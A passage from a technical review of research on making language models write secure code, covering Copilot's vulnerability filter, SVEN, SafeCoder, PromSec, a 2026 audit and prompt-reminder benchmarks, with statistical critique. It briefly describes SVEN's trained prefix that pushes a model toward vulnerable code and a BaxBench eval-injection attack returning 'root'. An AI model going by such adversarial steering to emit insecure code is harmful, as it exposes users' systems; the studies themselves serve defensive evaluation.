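The trend is tentative for further reasons. It rests on six models, and one of them, Kimi K2, is listed at 32 billion parameters, whereas Santos de Moura and colleagues list a later version at one trillion. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, so its place on the size scale depends heavily on whether total or active parameters are counted. Three language models reached the verdicts by majority vote, and nobody ran an attack. Larger models may also turn more of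 the vague requests into code that counts as working, so more of their code on the hardest tasks would be checked for flaws.

If the trend is real, testing a security reminder only with well-written requests would miss the cases where large models have the most room to improve. A clearer description of the task might also help them as much as the reminder, so a fair test would have to separate the two effects.

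### What separates a product from a bare model

Apart from size, instruction tuning may determine whether a model acts on a sentence about security at all. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to carry out requests rather than just continue a text.

Reasoning is another difference, but its effect is hard to isolate because vendors usually change other things along with it. OpenAI's flagship gained reasoning between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and its single-attempt gap between working and secure code narrowed by about 20 points. Google made the same change between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, and the gap narrowed by only 6 or 7 points. When Cannavale and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, it still had a much smaller gap than GPT-4 Turbo, so other changes in training must account for part of OpenAI's improvement.

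A product's hidden instructions can also distort a test. If they already include a reminder to write secure code, a researcher who adds another is comparing two reminders with one, so a small gain doesn't mean that reminders have little effect on the model. Output filters, which block or replace some of the model's suggestions, also distort results by removing vulnerabilities before the researcher sees them. If the vendor changes any of these parts without notice during an experiment, the results with and without the fix come from different systems.

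Veracode and Santos de Moura et al. both tested models without the surrounding product, so their results describe the model inside an assistant better than the assistant itself. Neither set of results covers models released after August 2026. The newest models in the Santos de Moura study are GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, from July 2026, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August. Veracode's summer 2026 list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

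### Copilot before and after its vulnerability filter

Changes in a product such as GitHub Copilot are difficult to explain when several parts are updated at once. In February 2023, GitHub announced a filter that uses language models to imitate a static analyser. It checks suggestions as Copilot produces them, blocks insecure patterns and offers alternatives. GitHub named hard-coded passwords and keys, SQL injection and path injection as its targets. The same announcement introduced a new Codex model and a method that let Copilot use the code after the cursor as well as before it.

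Majdinasab and colleagues ran their replication after this update. The share of vulnerable Python suggestions fell from 36.54% in the 2021 study to 27.25%, or from 209 of 572 to 112 of 411. Adding up their results by weakness gives a much less even picture:

| Weakness | Named as a target of the filter? | Vulnerable in the original study | Vulnerable in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials | Yes | 13 of 66 | 0 of 47 |
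| Path traversal | Yes | 12 of 30 | 3 of 25 |
| SQL injection | Yes | 33 of 57 | 23 of 52 |
| Poorly protected passwords | No | 40 of 61 | 3 of 46 |
| Unsafe loading of untrusted data | No | 20 of 68 | 35 of 57 |

Hard-coded credentials disappeared, as they would if the filter worked. But the biggest fall was in poorly protected passwords, which GitHub had not named as a target. SQL injection remained common even though GitHub had named it, and in one SQL task the vulnerable share rose from 12 of 25 suggestions to 19 of 27. The new model may explain some of these changes.

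The measurements had changed too. Majdinasab and colleagues used a newer version of CodeQL that could not run the original study's custom queries for hard-coded credentials and one path traversal task, so they replaced those queries. They regard the newer CodeQL as one reason for the apparent improvement on credentials. They also removed duplicate suggestions more strictly. On one password task, most suggestions contained errors and counted as not vulnerable.

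The overall fall of 9 points therefore combines the effects of a new model, a filter and a different test, and the published results don't show how much each contributed. The same problem would affect a test of a security reminder on Copilot before and after February 2023. If the reminder prevented fewer vulnerabilities the second time, the new model might be less responsive to it, or the filter might already have caught the flaws that the reminder used to prevent.

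## Fixes developed on small or older models, and an independent audit

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty of a changing product by working on a model they fully control. SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024) did this by training open models to write secure code. PromSec (2024), developed mainly on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewrites the prompt instead. The original papers report large gains in security with little loss of functionality. A January 2026 audit found much smaller gains, although the audit itself has serious faults.

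### SVEN: a trained prefix

As a language model processes text, it computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers that influence every later word. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) adds a prefix, a short sequence of trained vectors in the same format, before the first word's hidden states. The prefix acts like text placed before the prompt, except that its vectors need not correspond to real words. It has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model, whose own weights do not change.

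They trained two prefixes for each model, one that favours secure code and one that favours vulnerable code. (The second shows how far an attacker could push the model.) The training data came from security fixes on GitHub. It consisted of 803 pairs of functions in Python, C and C++, before and after the fix, and covered nine weaknesses. In one pair, the original function puts a user's text straight into a web page, while the fixed one first passes it through an escaping function that makes it harmless. Only the changed code decides whether a function is secure, so the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, treats changed and unchanged code differently:

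```text
loss = L_LM + w_CT × L_CT + w_KL × L_KL
```

L_LM falls as each prefix makes its own kind of code more likely in the changed parts. L_CT compares the probabilities that the two prefixes give the same code there. Suppose the secure prefix gives the escaping function a probability of 0.6 and the vulnerable prefix gives it 0.2. L_CT is then −log(0.6/(0.6 + 0.2)), or about 0.29, and it approaches zero as the vulnerable prefix's probability approaches zero. L_KL covers the unchanged parts and grows when the prefix moves the model's word choices away from the original ones. Penalizing this shift helps keep the code working. The weights w_CT and w_KL set how much L_CT and L_KL count. If w_KL is too high, the prefix loses some of its control over security.

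He and Vechev tested SVEN on CodeGen, an open family of code-completion models, at 350 million, 2.7 billion and 6.1 billion parameters. They adapted 18 test tasks from the 2021 Copilot study and used CodeQL to check the security of the programs that compiled. At each size, SVEN raised the share of these programs that were secure from about 60% to more than 85%. The best result was at 2.7 billion parameters, where the share rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. On HumanEval, a separate set of ordinary programming problems, the same model's pass@1 fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. This is a loss of about a sixth of its working programs, though He and Vechev call such losses slight.

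SVEN helped less with weaknesses that were missing from its training data. The secure rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1% for four of them, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% for 13 others. He and Vechev also repeated the Copilot study's experiment on a single SQL task, changing the comments, formatting or neighbouring code in 16 ways. The security of CodeGen's code varied with these details, but with SVEN all the code was secure in every version. SQL injection is a favourable case, though, because a quarter of the training programs concerned it.

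### SafeCoder: security examples in instruction tuning

SVEN was designed for models that complete code. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder for models that follow requests. SafeCoder mixes security examples into instruction tuning.

Each security example has a request and two nearly identical programs, one secure and one vulnerable. For a request to generate an RSA encryption key, the secure program generates a 2,048-bit key and the vulnerable one a 1,024-bit key, which is below the recommended minimum. On these examples, SafeCoder trains only on the words that differ. If the model gives a word in the secure program a probability of P, the loss is −log P, as in ordinary training. For a word in the vulnerable program, the loss is −log(1 − P), which penalises the model for giving that word a high probability. If the model gives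 "1024" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.3, but at a probability of 0.1 the loss is only 0.1. The ordinary instruction examples, which make up most of the training, preserve the model's other skills.

Good security examples are scarce. He and colleagues started with more than 145 million recorded code changes on GitHub and used simple filters to find about 150,000 that looked like security fixes. They could run CodeQL on about 25,000 of these. In 1,211 cases, it found a weakness before the change and none after. They rebalanced and cleaned this collection, leaving 465 examples that covered 23 weaknesses and six languages, and added SVEN's data.

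The SafeCoder study trained six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 60 tasks. With SafeCoder, 89% to 93% of the programs were secure, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning. Pass@1 on HumanEval fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. Size made little difference to security within this narrow range, since 92.1% of programs were secure with the 1-billion-parameter StarCoder and 91.2% with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

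The gains did not extend reliably to weaknesses absent from the training data. On tasks testing those weaknesses, StarCoder-1B's secure rate fell from 61.4% to 57.4%, CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2 barely changed, and only Mistral-7B clearly improved, from 57.7% to 67.4%. When He and colleagues left their new examples out of the training, StarCoder-1B's rate on the main tasks dropped from 92.1% to 74.1%. SafeCoder seems to teach models specific corrections more than how to write secure code in general.

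CodeQL both selected the new training examples and scored the results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to avoid only the flaws CodeQL can detect. As with SVEN, programs that did not parse or compile were excluded before scoring, and a separate set of tasks tested whether the code worked.

### PromSec: repaired code turned back into a prompt

PromSec leaves the model alone. Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2024), in *PromSec*, built a loop that repairs the code and then works out a better prompt from the repaired version:

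1. The language model writes a program from the user's prompt.
2. A static analyser, Bandit for Python or SpotBugs for Java, counts the weaknesses. If it finds none, the program is finished.
3. Otherwise PromSec converts the program into a graph, for example one that records the order in which its parts can run.
4. A separate neural network alters the graph to remove weaknesses, and PromSec turns the result back into code.
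5. The language model receives the repaired code and writes a prompt that could have produced it. That prompt starts the next round.

The fourth step uses a graph generative adversarial network. One part produces altered graphs while another learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first part towards realistic code. Training aims to reduce weaknesses and keep the altered graph similar to the original. Similarity is meant to preserve what the program does, but it doesn't guarantee this, because changing one small element of a graph can stop a program from working.

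Nazzal and colleagues ran PromSec with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 Python programs for up to 20 rounds. After one round, 68% of the programs still had at least one weakness, but few weaknesses remained at the end. Each program took an average of 14 calls to the language model and 71 seconds. To check that the programs still did their job, the researchers fed random inputs to 20 specially designed programs before and after the repair. The outputs matched in all 20, but the sample was small and favourable. When Dai and colleagues later ran functional tests on more than a thousand tasks, PromSec lowered the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs that were both secure and working.

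Nazzal and colleagues also tested transfer directly. They took prompts that PromSec had refined with GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave them to Google's Bard and to CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Very few weaknesses remained in the code that either model produced, and the researchers concluded that the prompts transfer well between models.

The result is hard to interpret because it consists only of weakness counts. A model that answered with a few harmless lines would score perfectly, and nobody tested whether the programs from Bard and CodeLlama worked. The refined prompts may also have described the repaired code in such detail that any competent model would reproduce it. The prompts would then transfer, but each would help only with its own task, and PromSec would have to run again for each new task. The test also didn't go from a small open model to a large proprietary one, since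 the prompts came from a proprietary model and the only receiving model of known size has 13 billion parameters.

### What an outsider can apply to a proprietary model

A SVEN prefix has to match the internal format of one particular model, and training it requires access to that model's calculations. Protecting another model requires training a new prefix, which He and Vechev did successfully for two more open models, InCoder and SantaCoder, so the training method transfers. The developers of a private model could also use SVEN, as He and Vechev point out, but their customers could not, because they lack access to the model's calculations.

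SafeCoder requires even more, because its users must control the instruction tuning. He et al. acknowledge that it does not cover models that are already instruction-tuned, which include practically every commercial assistant. Some vendors let customers fine-tune models on their own examples, but SafeCoder's penalty on vulnerable code would also require control over the loss function.

Two other approaches act while the model is writing. Constrained decoding restricts which word the model can choose next, so that the finished code includes or excludes certain text. For a program that opens files requested by visitors, a rule could require a function that keeps the path inside the permitted folder. CodeGuard+, one of the methods Dai and colleagues compared, works this way. Someone has to know a suitable rule for the task, and the software has to control each word choice, which ordinary access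 to a commercial model does not fully allow.

Steering vectors change the model's internal signals at the same stage. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* uses correction vectors of this kind, which also need access that a vendor's API does not give.

PromSec is the only method here that an outsider can run on a proprietary model without the vendor's help. The vendor may already have used a method like SafeCoder in training, in which case a customer's own fix could help less.

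### The audit's first test: different comments

In January 2026, Tessa and four colleagues at the University of Luxembourg published *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. They used the released versions of SVEN for CodeGen and SafeCoder for CodeLlama-7B, and ran PromSec with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the first stage, they kept each method's original security measure and changed the material around the task, mostly the comments. GPT-4o wrote the new text. Some comments contradicted good security advice, some rephrased the request as a beginner's informal question, and some tasks lost most of their comments. For PromSec, the auditors also added misleading remarks, worked examples or unused code.

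SVEN's secure rate on the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen started at 93.7% and fell by about 13 percentage points with contradictory comments and by 9 with informal questions. SafeCoder's rate fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with contradictory comments and by less than 3 points with each of the other changes. Both starting rates are close to those in the original papers, so the auditors seem to have set up both methods correctly.

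The drops show that neither method guarantees secure code, but they don't show how much of the benefit disappeared. The auditors did not test the changed comments on CodeGen without SVEN or on CodeLlama without SafeCoder. Almost any model would probably write less secure code if instructed in a comment to skip a check. If plain CodeGen also lost 13 points, SVEN's advantage over it would be as large as before.

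The auditors instructed GPT-4o to phrase the informal questions so that they would lead to the vulnerability. This is a harsher test than a novice's ordinary phrasing would be, but SafeCoder still lost only 2.7 points.

With contradictory comments, the secure rate for SVEN's second prefix, which was trained to produce vulnerable code, rose from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the comments had simply made the model write less secure code, the rate should have fallen. It seems more likely that the unfamiliar comments weakened both prefixes and moved CodeGen back towards its usual behaviour.

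PromSec's secure rate rose under every change, from 88% to between 90% and 98%. The auditors suggest this is because harder inputs trigger more rounds of repair. They also note that the measurement is weak, since Bandit alone determined both when PromSec stopped and whether the result was secure. Chance may also have contributed, because all nine changes were compared with the same starting rate and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers vary between runs. If the starting run happened to score low, every change would look beneficial.

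### The audit's second test: code that also has to work

For the second stage, the auditors used CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of vulnerability. Its unit tests, which run a program on prepared inputs, check whether the code works and whether it is secure. The auditors also checked the same programs with CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. The percentages below are out of all the programs the auditors requested, including those they never received.

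| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program produced | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Passed by CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passed by Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Passed by GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Secure and working in the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Non-functional in the unit tests | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

CodeQL passed between 7 and 22 times as many programs as the unit tests did. The auditors call this overestimation, but the ratio doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities CodeQL misses, because CodeQL doesn't check whether a program works. The programs that ran but failed the unit tests don't show how many it misses either, because the audit counts them all as insecure, whether they were vulnerable or just gave wrong answers.

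*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* also states that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs did not work, but those percentages refer to all the requested programs. Among the programs that CodeQL passed, the share must be higher for SVEN and SafeCoder, so the mistake understates the auditors' case for these two methods. For SVEN, CodeQL flagged 13.1% of the requested programs. Even if every one of those was broken, at least 32.9 of the 46.0 percentage points of broken code must have passed, which is half of everything CodeQL called secure. The same arithmetic gives a minimum of 44% for SafeCoder. The mistake makes little difference for PromSec, where the minimum is 59%, because CodeQL passed nearly everything.

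Two examples show what "non-functional" can mean. In one, PromSec produced code that generated a strong encryption key but left out the function the task required, so the unit tests had nothing to call. A developer could fix that quickly. In the other, PromSec's code crashed because it expected a web request in the wrong format, although CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure.

### A consensus rate that contradicts the unit tests

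The auditors' headline measure is a consensus rate. A program is supposed to count only if CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all find it secure and it also passes the unit tests. This rate can therefore never exceed the share that pass the unit tests alone. In the published results it does so in every case:

| Comments | Measure | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
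| Original | Consensus | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
| Contradictory | Unit tests | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Contradictory | Consensus | 9.3% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Informal question | Unit tests | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Informal question | Consensus | 3.4% | 4.3% | 15.2% |

The most likely explanation is that the consensus calculation left out the unit tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus rates are within a tenth of a point of GPT-4o's pass rates under all three kinds of comments. GPT-4o was by far the strictest of the three judges, so a consensus that ignored the unit tests would usually match its result. For PromSec, the consensus rate is a little lower than GPT-4o's, which would happen if Bandit rejected some programs that GPT-4o accepted.

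The error changes the conclusions. Contradictory comments made SVEN and PromSec slightly better as measured by the consensus rate, but in the unit tests they cut the share of secure and working programs from 5.8% to 1.3% for SVEN and from 13.3% to 3.1% for PromSec. The range in the paper's abstract for rates under such changes, 3% to 17%, relies on the faulty figures; the range from the unit tests is 1.3% to 4.8%.

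These numbers are small enough to need careful interpretation. SafeCoder's change from 3.0% to 2.8% amounts to about one of the 670 programs requested. Part of its decline with informal questions occurred because it produced a program in only 45.7% of cases, down from 73.4%. An empty answer doesn't help the developer, but it doesn't introduce a vulnerability into a product.

### Two further problems with the second test

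*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* concludes that the security methods damage working code, but it reports no CodeSecEval results for the same models before the fix. It reports results for CodeGen without SVEN only on HumanEval, where the 2.7-billion-parameter version solves 14.0% of the problems at the first attempt. A model that weak would write a lot of broken code with or without SVEN. The audit's HumanEval figures for CodeGen and SafeCoder are also identical to those in the original papers, so they add little independent evidence of damage.

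Dai and colleagues did make that comparison for all three methods, and they too found many programs that stopped working. The audit's general conclusion may well be right, but most of the evidence for it comes from Dai and colleagues' experiments.

The unit tests can also be unfair. In one of the audit's case studies, the model must write a function that loads a login token with pickle, a Python format that can run hidden commands when a program opens it. The test supplies a token in JSON, which pickle cannot read. To pass, the function must also reject a forged signature, which the printed request doesn't mention, by returning one exact English sentence. A program that follows the request will fail, and even an expert who wrote a secure alternative would be unlikely to guess the sentence.

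A single faulty task doesn't invalidate a benchmark, but it makes rates as low as 3% or 6% hard to interpret, because a perfect programmer might also score far below 100%. Results for the unmodified models would also have helped, because those models would have faced the same unfair tests.

### What the audit implies for larger models

The largest open model in the audit has 7 billion parameters, and the only proprietary one is GPT-3.5 Turbo. The auditors argue that all three methods depend on surface patterns in the text and not on an understanding of security. If they are right, a larger model trained with SafeCoder might be just as sensitive to changes in comments. It might also be less sensitive, because it could recognise the same risk in unfamiliar wording, or more sensitive, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow bad ones more closely. The audit can't be used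 to tell which is right, because each method ran on a different model and the CodeSecEval results do not compare sizes.

The finding about analysers is more likely to hold for larger models, because CodeQL does not check whether a program works, no matter what wrote it. The resulting error should be smaller for a model that rarely writes broken code, unless the fix makes it write more. A 30-point gain measured with CodeQL on a 7-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor predictor of the gain for a commercial assistant, whose users cannot apply SVEN or SafeCoder anyway.

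Users of large proprietary models can apply PromSec, but it did not measurably help GPT-4o in Dai and colleagues' experiments on BigCodeBench. Those experiments are the best available evidence of whether it would help on such models.

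## General instructions to write secure code

A security reminder is much simpler than PromSec, since it only adds a sentence asking for secure code to the prompt, without naming a particular weakness. Some tests of such reminders found clear gains in security, others found no measurable effect, and one found that a model wrote less working code.

### What a reminder leaves to the model

A reminder to write secure code makes a model more likely to write careful code if training has linked the reminder's words to such code. But the reminder contains no information about the task. Given only a reminder, a model writing the `find_items` function in the first section still has to notice that an attacker may control `name`, realise that this allows SQL injection, remember placeholders, and use them without changing what the function returns. A mistake at any step can leave the flaw in place or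 break the function. A hint that names SQL injection identifies the danger for the model.

Reasoning models can work through these steps before they write any code. Other models have to get the steps right as they write, so a reminder would probably help them less.

The earliest evidence comes from products that have since changed. In the 2021 Copilot study, asking for security in a comment did not appear to help. A 2024 experiment that altered Copilot's prompts produced, in the best case, 16% fewer insecure samples. In 2025, Bruni and colleagues benchmarked prompting techniques for secure code on OpenAI's GPT models. *The Language of Security* notes that most research on security prompts has used proprietary models. For security reminders, then, whether results carry over from one large model to the next is a bigger question than whether they carry over from small models to large ones.

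### Three prompts for the same web backends

*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) compared a reminder with an oracle hint on the same tasks. Each task in the benchmark is to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests. The benchmark pairs each of 28 scenarios, such as a forum or a shopping cart, with each of 14 frameworks (software that provides the basic structure of a web application) in six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

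Each program runs in an isolated environment and undergoes functional tests, then attacks written by security experts. One scenario is a calculator that receives an expression such as "1 + 2*3" and returns the result. Qwen2.5 72B, an open model, passed the expression to Python's `eval` function, which runs any Python expression, not just arithmetic. The attack sent an expression that ran the system command `whoami`, and the calculator returned "root", the name of the server's administrator account. With security instructions in the prompt, the same model wrote a version that accepted only arithmetic operations.

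The three prompts differ only in what they add about security:

- The first adds nothing.
- The second adds a general reminder: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities."
- The third adds an oracle hint, which consists of the same reminder followed by the weaknesses that could arise in the scenario, each with a description.

Vero and colleagues call the oracle hint unrealistic because a developer would rarely know every weakness in advance. They included it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve.

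The secure-and-correct rate is demanding here because each scenario covers 3.3 weaknesses on average and a program has to withstand every attack. Without a reminder, OpenAI's o1 passed the functional tests on 60% of tasks, the highest share of any model, but none of the 11 models had a secure-and-correct rate above 35%. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

The general reminder considerably raised the secure-and-correct rate for the three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but made no significant difference for the non-reasoning models. The oracle hint produced the highest secure-and-correct rate for every model compared, but generally reduced the number of working programs. Vero and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning is crucial for anticipating vulnerabilities that the prompt does not name.

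### Which models responded to the reminder

The results for individual weaknesses mostly support that conclusion, with one notable exception. The next table gives the share of working programs that were vulnerable to cross-site scripting, counting only scenarios where it could occur.

| Model | Reasoning model? | No reminder | General reminder | Oracle hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 96% | 63% | 5% |
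| OpenAI o3-mini | Yes | 74% | 42% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 83% | 33% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 70% | 45% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 85% | 70% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84% | 90% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| Codestral | No | 75% | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | No | 80% | 77% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 88% | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 100% | 95% | 77% |

The two DeepSeek models are the best available comparison of a reasoning and a non-reasoning model. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so they are the same size. Without a reminder, their programs were almost equally prone to cross-site scripting. The reminder cut R1's rate by 50 percentage points and left V3's practically unchanged. Vero and colleagues ran the reasoning models only once per task, so R1's figures come from at most 98 programs per prompt. Even if only 40 of those worked,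 the margin of error on the drop would be about 19 points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the exception, because the reminder lowered its rate by 25 points even though it is not a reasoning model. Its path traversal rate also fell, from 19% to 6%. Reasoning therefore seems helpful but not strictly necessary for acting on a reminder. These gains may not have shown up in Claude's secure-and-correct rate because a program with two flaws still counts as insecure after the model fixes one. Claude's rate for poorly protected credentials was 55% with and without the reminder.

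Log injection allows a fairer comparison because nearly all models start out bad at preventing it. In BaxBench's logging scenario, between 91% and 100% of each model's working programs were vulnerable without a reminder. With a reminder, the rates fell to between 71% and 83% for the reasoning models and to 65% for Claude, while the other seven models stayed at 100%. The models divided the same way on cross-site scripting, but the evidence here is weaker because there is only one logging scenario, so the figures for each reasoning model come from at most 14 programs per prompt.

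Model size made little difference to the effect of the reminder, which barely changed the cross-site scripting rate of either Qwen2.5 7B, the only small open model in the test, or the 72-billion-parameter version. On other weaknesses, the oracle hint helped the larger model more. It lowered that model's path traversal rate from 30% to 2% and its log injection rate from 100% to 41%. The smaller model's path traversal rate fell only from 19% to 17%, and its log injection rate stayed at 100%. A larger model may be better at acting on a warning, even if neither model can work out the warning for itself.

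### Some flaws respond more than others

The effect of a reminder also depends on the task. Averaged over all the models' working programs, the reminder halved code injection in the calculator scenario, from 46% to 23%. Several non-reasoning models, including both Qwen2.5 models, improved on this weakness. The danger of `eval` is well known, so a reminder may be enough for a model to avoid it. Cross-site scripting fell from 82% to 45% in the wiki scenario but rose from 79% to 87% in the warehouse scenario.

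Some flaws persisted even when the prompt named them. In a scenario for storing users' secrets, 98% to 100% of working programs protected credentials poorly under all three prompts. In another scenario, where the program converts a zip file to text, the share of programs that an attacker could overload fell only from 83% to 81% with the reminder and to 78% with the oracle hint.

The reminder's effect also depends on the framework. It reduced path traversal from 18% to 7% in programs written with Ruby on Rails, but the rate stayed at about 80% in programs written with Actix, a Rust framework. Only the oracle hint lowered the Actix rate, to 22%.

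These averages give more weight to the non-reasoning models, which wrote ten programs per task instead of one. They also include only working programs, so a rate could fall just because the reminder broke some vulnerable programs.

### How much 50 prompts can show

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report a much smaller effect. They gave 50 security-sensitive programming tasks to five models, once with an ordinary system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and once with a security prompt. The mean vulnerability rate fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. They dismiss the change as noise and conclude that security instructions are not enough.

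Their security prompt was more specific than a pure reminder. It told models to apply best practices and to guard against integer overflow, which happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. Even so, the rate for memory allocation, where this flaw is common, hardly changed. With 50 tasks per model, the percentages convert easily into numbers of vulnerable programs:

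| Model | Ordinary prompt | Security prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 of 50 | 35 of 50 | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 of 50 | 31 of 50 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 33 of 50 | 29 of 50 | −4 |
| Mistral Large | 33 of 50 | 27 of 50 | −6 |
| All five | 162 of 250 | 152 of 250 | −10 |

If p is the vulnerability rate and n the number of tasks, the usual 95% margins of error are

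```text
one rate:          1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )
a difference:      1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )
```

With 50 tasks and a rate of around 65%, the margin of error is 13 percentage points for a single rate and 19 for the difference between two. All five changes are well under 19 points, so Mistral's 12-point improvement and Llama's 2-point deterioration could both be due to chance.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the two sets of programs as unrelated, although both prompts used the same tasks. A paired test looks only at the tasks whose result changed. If the security prompt had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to have improved or got worse. Mistral's net improvement was six programs. If six tasks improved and none got worse, the probability of a result this one-sided in either direction would be 3%. If seven improved and one got worse, it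 would be 7%. For GPT-4o, even four improvements and no regressions would give 12.5%. At the usual 5% threshold, only Mistral's result could therefore be statistically significant, and only if no task got worse. Even then, one result at the 3% level would not be surprising with five models tested.

Combining the five models narrows the margin of error, but the average drop of 4 points still has a margin of about 8.5 points, so the true effect could be anything from a rise of 4 or 5 points to a fall of about 12. The real margin is probably different, because all five models answered the same 50 prompts. With separate samples, distinguishing a 4-point drop from zero would require about 1,100 tasks per prompt. The study therefore cannot show that the security prompt had no effect, but it does make a halving of the vulnerability rate very unlikely on these tasks with this analyser.

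The analyser is a further limitation. Blain and Noiseux used COBALT, which comes from their own company, Cobalt AI. It looks for suspicious patterns and, for some of them, uses a mathematical solver called Z3 to search for an input that triggers the flaw. A typical case is a C program that reserves memory for n whole numbers of 4 bytes each without checking n. If n is 1,073,741,825, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes. A 32-bit counter cannot hold that number and wraps around to 4, so the program reserves only 4 bytes and then writes far beyond them.

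The arithmetic is right for 32-bit calculations, but C on a 64-bit computer normally computes this size with 64 bits, and the same n does not make it wrap around. So some flagged programs could be safe on the machines where they would usually run. Blain and Noiseux did trigger real faults in six of the seven programs they selected. But 72 of the 162 findings under the ordinary prompt were based only on patterns, and the 4-point change does not measure whether the programs still worked.

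In a separate test, Blain and Noiseux asked the models to review 89 of their own programs for security flaws. Z3 had found a flaw in each program, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. This fits the idea that a model may be able to recognize a weakness in review and still introduce it when writing code. The test included no secure programs, however, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

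### The cost in working and longer code

A security reminder can also make code worse. *RealSec-bench* consists of 105 Java tasks from 30 real projects. In each, the model writes one function from a description that does not mention security. The security version of the prompt adds five guidelines, based partly on a public secure-coding standard and partly on the types of weakness found in the benchmark. With these guidelines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass@1 fell from 16.2% to 9.5%, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 wrote more programs that were both secure and correct, without losing functionality. Overall, the five models showed no significant improvement.

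Claude's number of working programs fell from 17 to 10. By the same paired test, this drop would be statistically significant if eight tasks broke and one started working (p = 0.04), but not if nine broke and two started working (p = 0.07). Chance could also have contributed, because Claude was the one model of five that stood out and the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. The drop is a reason to check for lost functionality, but it doesn't prove that guidelines harm this model.

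The gains for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 are based on few programs too. Without the guidelines, no model had a secure-and-correct rate above 6%, or six of the 105 tasks. More than half the tasks concern log injection, so the overall result mostly reflects one weakness. *RealSec-bench* judged security with CodeQL and then used language models to discard false alarms. On a sample of 89 alerts, this step raised the share of correct alerts from 45% to 82%, but it cannot recover flaws that CodeQL missed.

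Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, measured functionality on a larger set of 185 Python tasks. They tested seven proprietary models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Their security prompt follows the practice of Bruni and colleagues. It contains an instruction to prioritise security and five rules, such as validating all input and avoiding `eval`. The prompt did not significantly change any model's correctness. The largest difference was an improvement of 2.7 points for GPT-4o.

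The prompt did make every model write longer and more complex code. On the 120 tasks that every model solved with both prompts, the average program grew by about 15% for GPT-4o, 58% for GPT-5.6 Sol and almost 100% for Claude Sonnet 5. The newer models evidently acted on the instruction. Siddeeq and colleagues had no security tests, so it is unknown whether the extra code prevents attacks. They counted alerts from Bandit and Semgrep, and the counts did not fall consistently.

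Those analysers had little to detect. On the 120 tasks, Bandit raised between 8 and 21 alerts for each combination of model and prompt, compared with 12 for the researchers' own solutions. Semgrep raised only one alert across all the models' programs and the researchers' solutions. Most tasks were ordinary programming exercises, and only 15 were about cryptography, login or access tokens. With so few flaws to remove, a reminder can hardly show a benefit. Siddeeq and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish whether the code became more secure.

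Their first attempt also shows how a limit on answer length can make a security prompt seem to reduce correctness when it doesn't. They originally limited most models to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. This cut off some answers, and the security prompt makes answers longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correctness with the security prompt was 83.8% at first. After they raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, it was 91.4%, the same as with the ordinary prompt. *RealSec-bench* gave its models a context window of 4,096 tokens, which may have left too little room for some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longer answers, though nothing in the published results confirms this.

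### Copying a tested prompt to another model

All these prompts ask for secure code, but only BaxBench's reminder is completely general. The others mix general advice with rules about overflow, `eval` or the weaknesses in a particular benchmark. A rule against `eval` could help with a Python calculator but do nothing for memory allocation in C. Someone who copies a successful prompt therefore needs to know which part helped and whether the new task has the same risk.

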